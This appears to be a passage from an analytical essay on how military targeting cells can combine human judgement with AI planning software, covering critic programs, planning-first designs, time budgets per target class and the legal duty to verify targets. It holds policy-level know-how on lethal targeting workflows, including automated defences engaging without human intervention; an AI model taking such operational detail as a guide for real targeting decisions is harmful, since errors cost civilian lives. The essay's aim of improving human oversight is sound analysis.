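Nobody seems to have timed this design in a targeting cell. In the closest work, *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (1998), Cohen, Freeman and Thompson trained naval officers to judge whether an approaching aircraft means to attack. The officers learned to imagine that an infallible crystal ball shows their conclusion is wrong, and then to explain how the evidence could still look as it does. In the launcher case, an officer who has to explain how the truck could be harmless may realize that it could be carrying pipes.

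An incident in the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya, shows how quickly a second explanation can help. An aircraft appeared close to an American warship, flew towards it at the speed of a military plane and ignored radio calls. Then it began to circle. The tactical action officer suspected an attacker whose radar had failed. The captain suggested a friendly pilot with a broken radio, trying but failing to fly the triangle that returning aircraft use to identify themselves. The captain was right, though he kept weapons ready in case he was wrong.

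*Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, by Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, reports a US Army experiment in which training officers to doubt themselves did not make them less confident in their evaluations. This finding is relevant to commanders who may fear that such training will make officers hesitate.

Software can help with the single judgement without giving an answer. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes tools that supply evidence for and against the options a person is considering. If the officer says "launcher", the software might report that the truck's length fits but that launchers usually travel with an escort and this truck is alone. In a poll during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred an adviser who just gave an answer. The poll is weak evidence of how people behave under pressure, and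 Miller notes that in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment people least liked the designs that most reduced overreliance.

Miller gives no timings. He recommends the approach for decisions that matter, come up rarely and leave time to explore. Fast targeting decisions usually meet only the first condition. His proposal is more realistic for one question about one truck than for a whole strike plan.

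The protection also depends on checking the right thing. According to intelligence officers, whose account is disputed, the only check they made on Lavender's targets was the wrong one.

### People and software planning in parallel

The cell can plan at the same time as the software and compare the two plans at the end. The software finishes in a minute and its plan stays hidden, so the cell saves almost no time if it works for the full 19 minutes. It can save time by stopping early. With 15 minutes available, officers could plan for 10 minutes, then reveal the software's plan and spend 3 minutes judging it. Even if their own plan is incomplete, they will already have studied the ground.

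Some pilots did this unprompted, ignoring the software's recommendation until they had formed their own view. When Hamburg closed, three of the eight pilots who had only recommendations didn't start from them. Two of those three thought of the traffic at Hanover, and no one else in the group did. The numbers are tiny, and pilots who ignore software may simply be more careful.

Comparing the plans can itself take a long time. The cell's plan may send the jets in from the north and the software's plan from the east, and both approaches may be fine. Officers then have to work out whether the difference is a fault, which is a common problem with comparative critics. Agreement doesn't prove the plans are sound either, since both may avoid the same listed buildings and hit the same unlisted clinic.

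In a faster version, one officer in the cell studies the target without seeing the software's plan while the others review the plan. A pilot in Zhang and colleagues' study described a captain's habit of keeping quiet until the first officer has given an opinion, so that the two views stay independent. Splitting the cell this way adds little time but leaves fewer people to review the plan.

### Switching designs by stakes, difficulty and time

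Cohen and colleagues taught naval officers a rule called the quick test for deciding when to stop and think. Officers should probably act at once unless the delay carries acceptable risk, a mistake would be serious, and the situation is unusual in some way. A targeting cell could use the software's plan by default and make its own plan, with a critic, only when a target meets all three conditions.

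If officers planned first for one target in five, the average time in the worked example would be 10.6 minutes per plan (one-fifth of 21 plus four-fifths of 8). At 500 targets a day, that would occupy 3.7 cells, compared with 7.3 if officers planned first for every target and 2.8 if they never did.

It makes sense to spend the extra minutes on difficult cases, where people's own work seems to help most. In the alien puzzles, the people who most often copied the software gained from answering first only on hard questions. Irandoust describes a study of blood specialists identifying antibodies, some with a program that did the task for them and others with one that critiqued their work. When the software's knowledge was sufficient, the two groups made similar numbers of errors. In a case where it wasn't, misdiagnoses rose by 29 percent among people using the automated version.

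Such a case is hard to recognise beforehand. The school at Minab met two of the conditions, since staff could have delayed the strike and a mistake had terrible consequences. But it looked like an ordinary military building in the database, so an officer applying the quick test would probably have approved the strike. According to Cohen and colleagues, experienced officers are better at recognising these cases because they estimate the available time from details of the situation and notice when it doesn't quite fit a familiar pattern. But in a large war, many officers will be new to the job.

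A headquarters could have software flag targets using measurable facts, such as a record more than two years old, a public map that shows a school, or two sources that disagree, instead of relying on a feeling that something is unusual. The age threshold needs care, because if it flagged most of the target list, as it might have done before the first strikes on Iran, the cell would be back to planning everything by hand.

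### A second program that critiques the first

The fastest option is for software to critique a machine-generated plan before officers see it. An essay in War on the Rocks calls for AI to act as a "live red team" that keeps testing targeting recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. Nobody has to type in a machine-generated plan, so this avoids the data entry that Disciple-COA required.

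In the worked example, suppose the second program flags 70 percent of faulty plans and the first then produces a new plan for each. If the faults are independent, the cell takes about 6 minutes per plan instead of 8 because officers have fewer plans to redo, and missed faults fall from 9 percent to about 3 percent. No other design in the example is both faster and safer than a recommending aid alone.

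Those figures assume that the two programs fail on different plans. If 5 of the original 100 plans contain a fault from shared data, missed faults fall only to about 9 percent, and about 70 percent of them are errors that neither program could detect. To catch these, the second program needs information that the first didn't use, such as a recent satellite image, because a critic that uses the same records mostly checks arithmetic.

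People also stop making their own plans, and they may review less carefully, because an officer who knows a plan has already passed a check has more reason to approve it quickly. The War on the Rocks essay concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. It also describes a "triage trap", in which software decides which options a commander ever sees. A second program could check every plan the first one proposes and never notice an option the first left out.

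### Matching the design to the target

The table applies the worked example's figures to each class of target. The times exclude work done before the target appears. The row for expected dynamic targets allows 3 minutes to confirm the plan and 1 minute for the judgement.

| Class of target | Design that fits best | Minutes on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | own plan with a critic, or a machine plan with a long review | 21 or more |
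| Dynamic, expected | plan critiqued in advance, then one fresh judgement | 4 |
| Dynamic, unexpected | machine plan, second program, one judgement | 7 |
| Time-sensitive | the same, with more of the time spent on identification | 7 or more |
| Incoming fire | critique of the defence settings beforehand | none |

**Deliberate targets** leave time for any of the designs. Whether people should plan first depends on the quality of the software. For old buildings, comparing the record with a recent picture matters more than who plans first. Planners can make this comparison weeks ahead and repeat it on the morning of the strike in case a school has moved in.

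Outside deliberate targeting, a critic is best suited to **expected dynamic targets**, because officers can make the whole plan themselves and have it checked without rushing. If the jets or the launcher are not where the plan assumed, the cell should treat the target as unexpected rather than force the old plan to fit.

**Unexpected dynamic targets** range from a launcher that may leave in 15 minutes to a bridge that has suddenly become important, so the label "dynamic" isn't enough to decide which design to use. The machine plan and the single judgement suit the launcher. The bridge can't move, so the cell can usually take 21 minutes and should consider planning first.

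For a time-sensitive target, the commander rules that the force will accept more risk, and a targeting cell may take that as permission to skip checks. But bombing the wrong man wastes lives and the chance to stop the wanted one. One officer should keep looking for other explanations of what the drone shows while the rest of the cell prepares the strike. For a wanted leader, staff can also decide in advance which places they will not bomb.

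**Incoming fire** often leaves no time for a person to make a plan or for a critic to check it. A missile 45 seconds away needs an immediate response, and automated defences can complete an engagement without human intervention, within limits people have set. Officers can use a critic to check those limits beforehand, for example by replaying a week of airline traffic to see whether the system would have fired on any of it. When an unidentified aircraft is several minutes away, the crew still has time to consider what else it might be.

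### The dispute over slowing down

Cohen and colleagues cite two disasters in the Persian Gulf as opposite kinds of failure, and these help explain why officers and lawyers disagree. In 1987 the crew of the American frigate Stark did not fire on an approaching Iraqi aircraft, whose missiles killed 37 sailors. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Officers who see speed as protection want to avoid another Stark, and can also point to the people under Iranian missiles in 2026, while human rights lawyers think first of the airliner.

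The law of war sets no minimum time for verifying a target. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not. Britain and several other states understand "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

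Lawyers who want more time argue that the duty to verify can require the cell to wait for another drone pass if one is practically possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has also argued that people using AI in such decisions need enough time for their own judgement. Officers can answer that military considerations include the launcher's next shot and the danger to a crew circling within range of air defences.

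Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different deadlines. A launcher about to fire may leave no time for a ten-minute check, but a commander's goal of 500 strikes a day does not rule one out. Most strikes in the 2026 Iran campaign seem to have had deadlines set by commanders, so the officers' best argument covers only a minority of them.

A faster critiquing aid could also make the law more demanding in practice. If comparing a target with a public map takes two seconds, a commander will struggle to argue that the comparison was not feasible, even when time is short.

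The War on the Rocks essay argues that militaries can't keep their present form of human oversight at the new tempo. It divides a day by the 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign and gets about 86 seconds per targeting decision. That figure assumes a single office made every decision that day, one after another. Twenty cells working in parallel would have nearly 29 minutes for each decision, and staff had prepared those first strikes long before. The 86 seconds is still a fair warning about relying on a single senior officer to approve everything.

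The essay also explains why a lawful strike may still need time. In British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. The essay gives the example of a wanted enemy commander who is about to leave a compound while secretly negotiating a ceasefire. Killing him might be legal but wreck the talks, and its author doubts that any algorithm can settle the matter. But staff could decide days earlier what to do if he appeared, so that they would then only need to check whether the talks were still going on.

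The essay proposes that allied governments agree on which judgements must stay with people. A rule could require an officer to record what the object is and who is near it before seeing the software's answer. This would be more flexible than a fixed minimum review time and would give investigators a record to examine, but a tired officer could still enter the same answer by rote.
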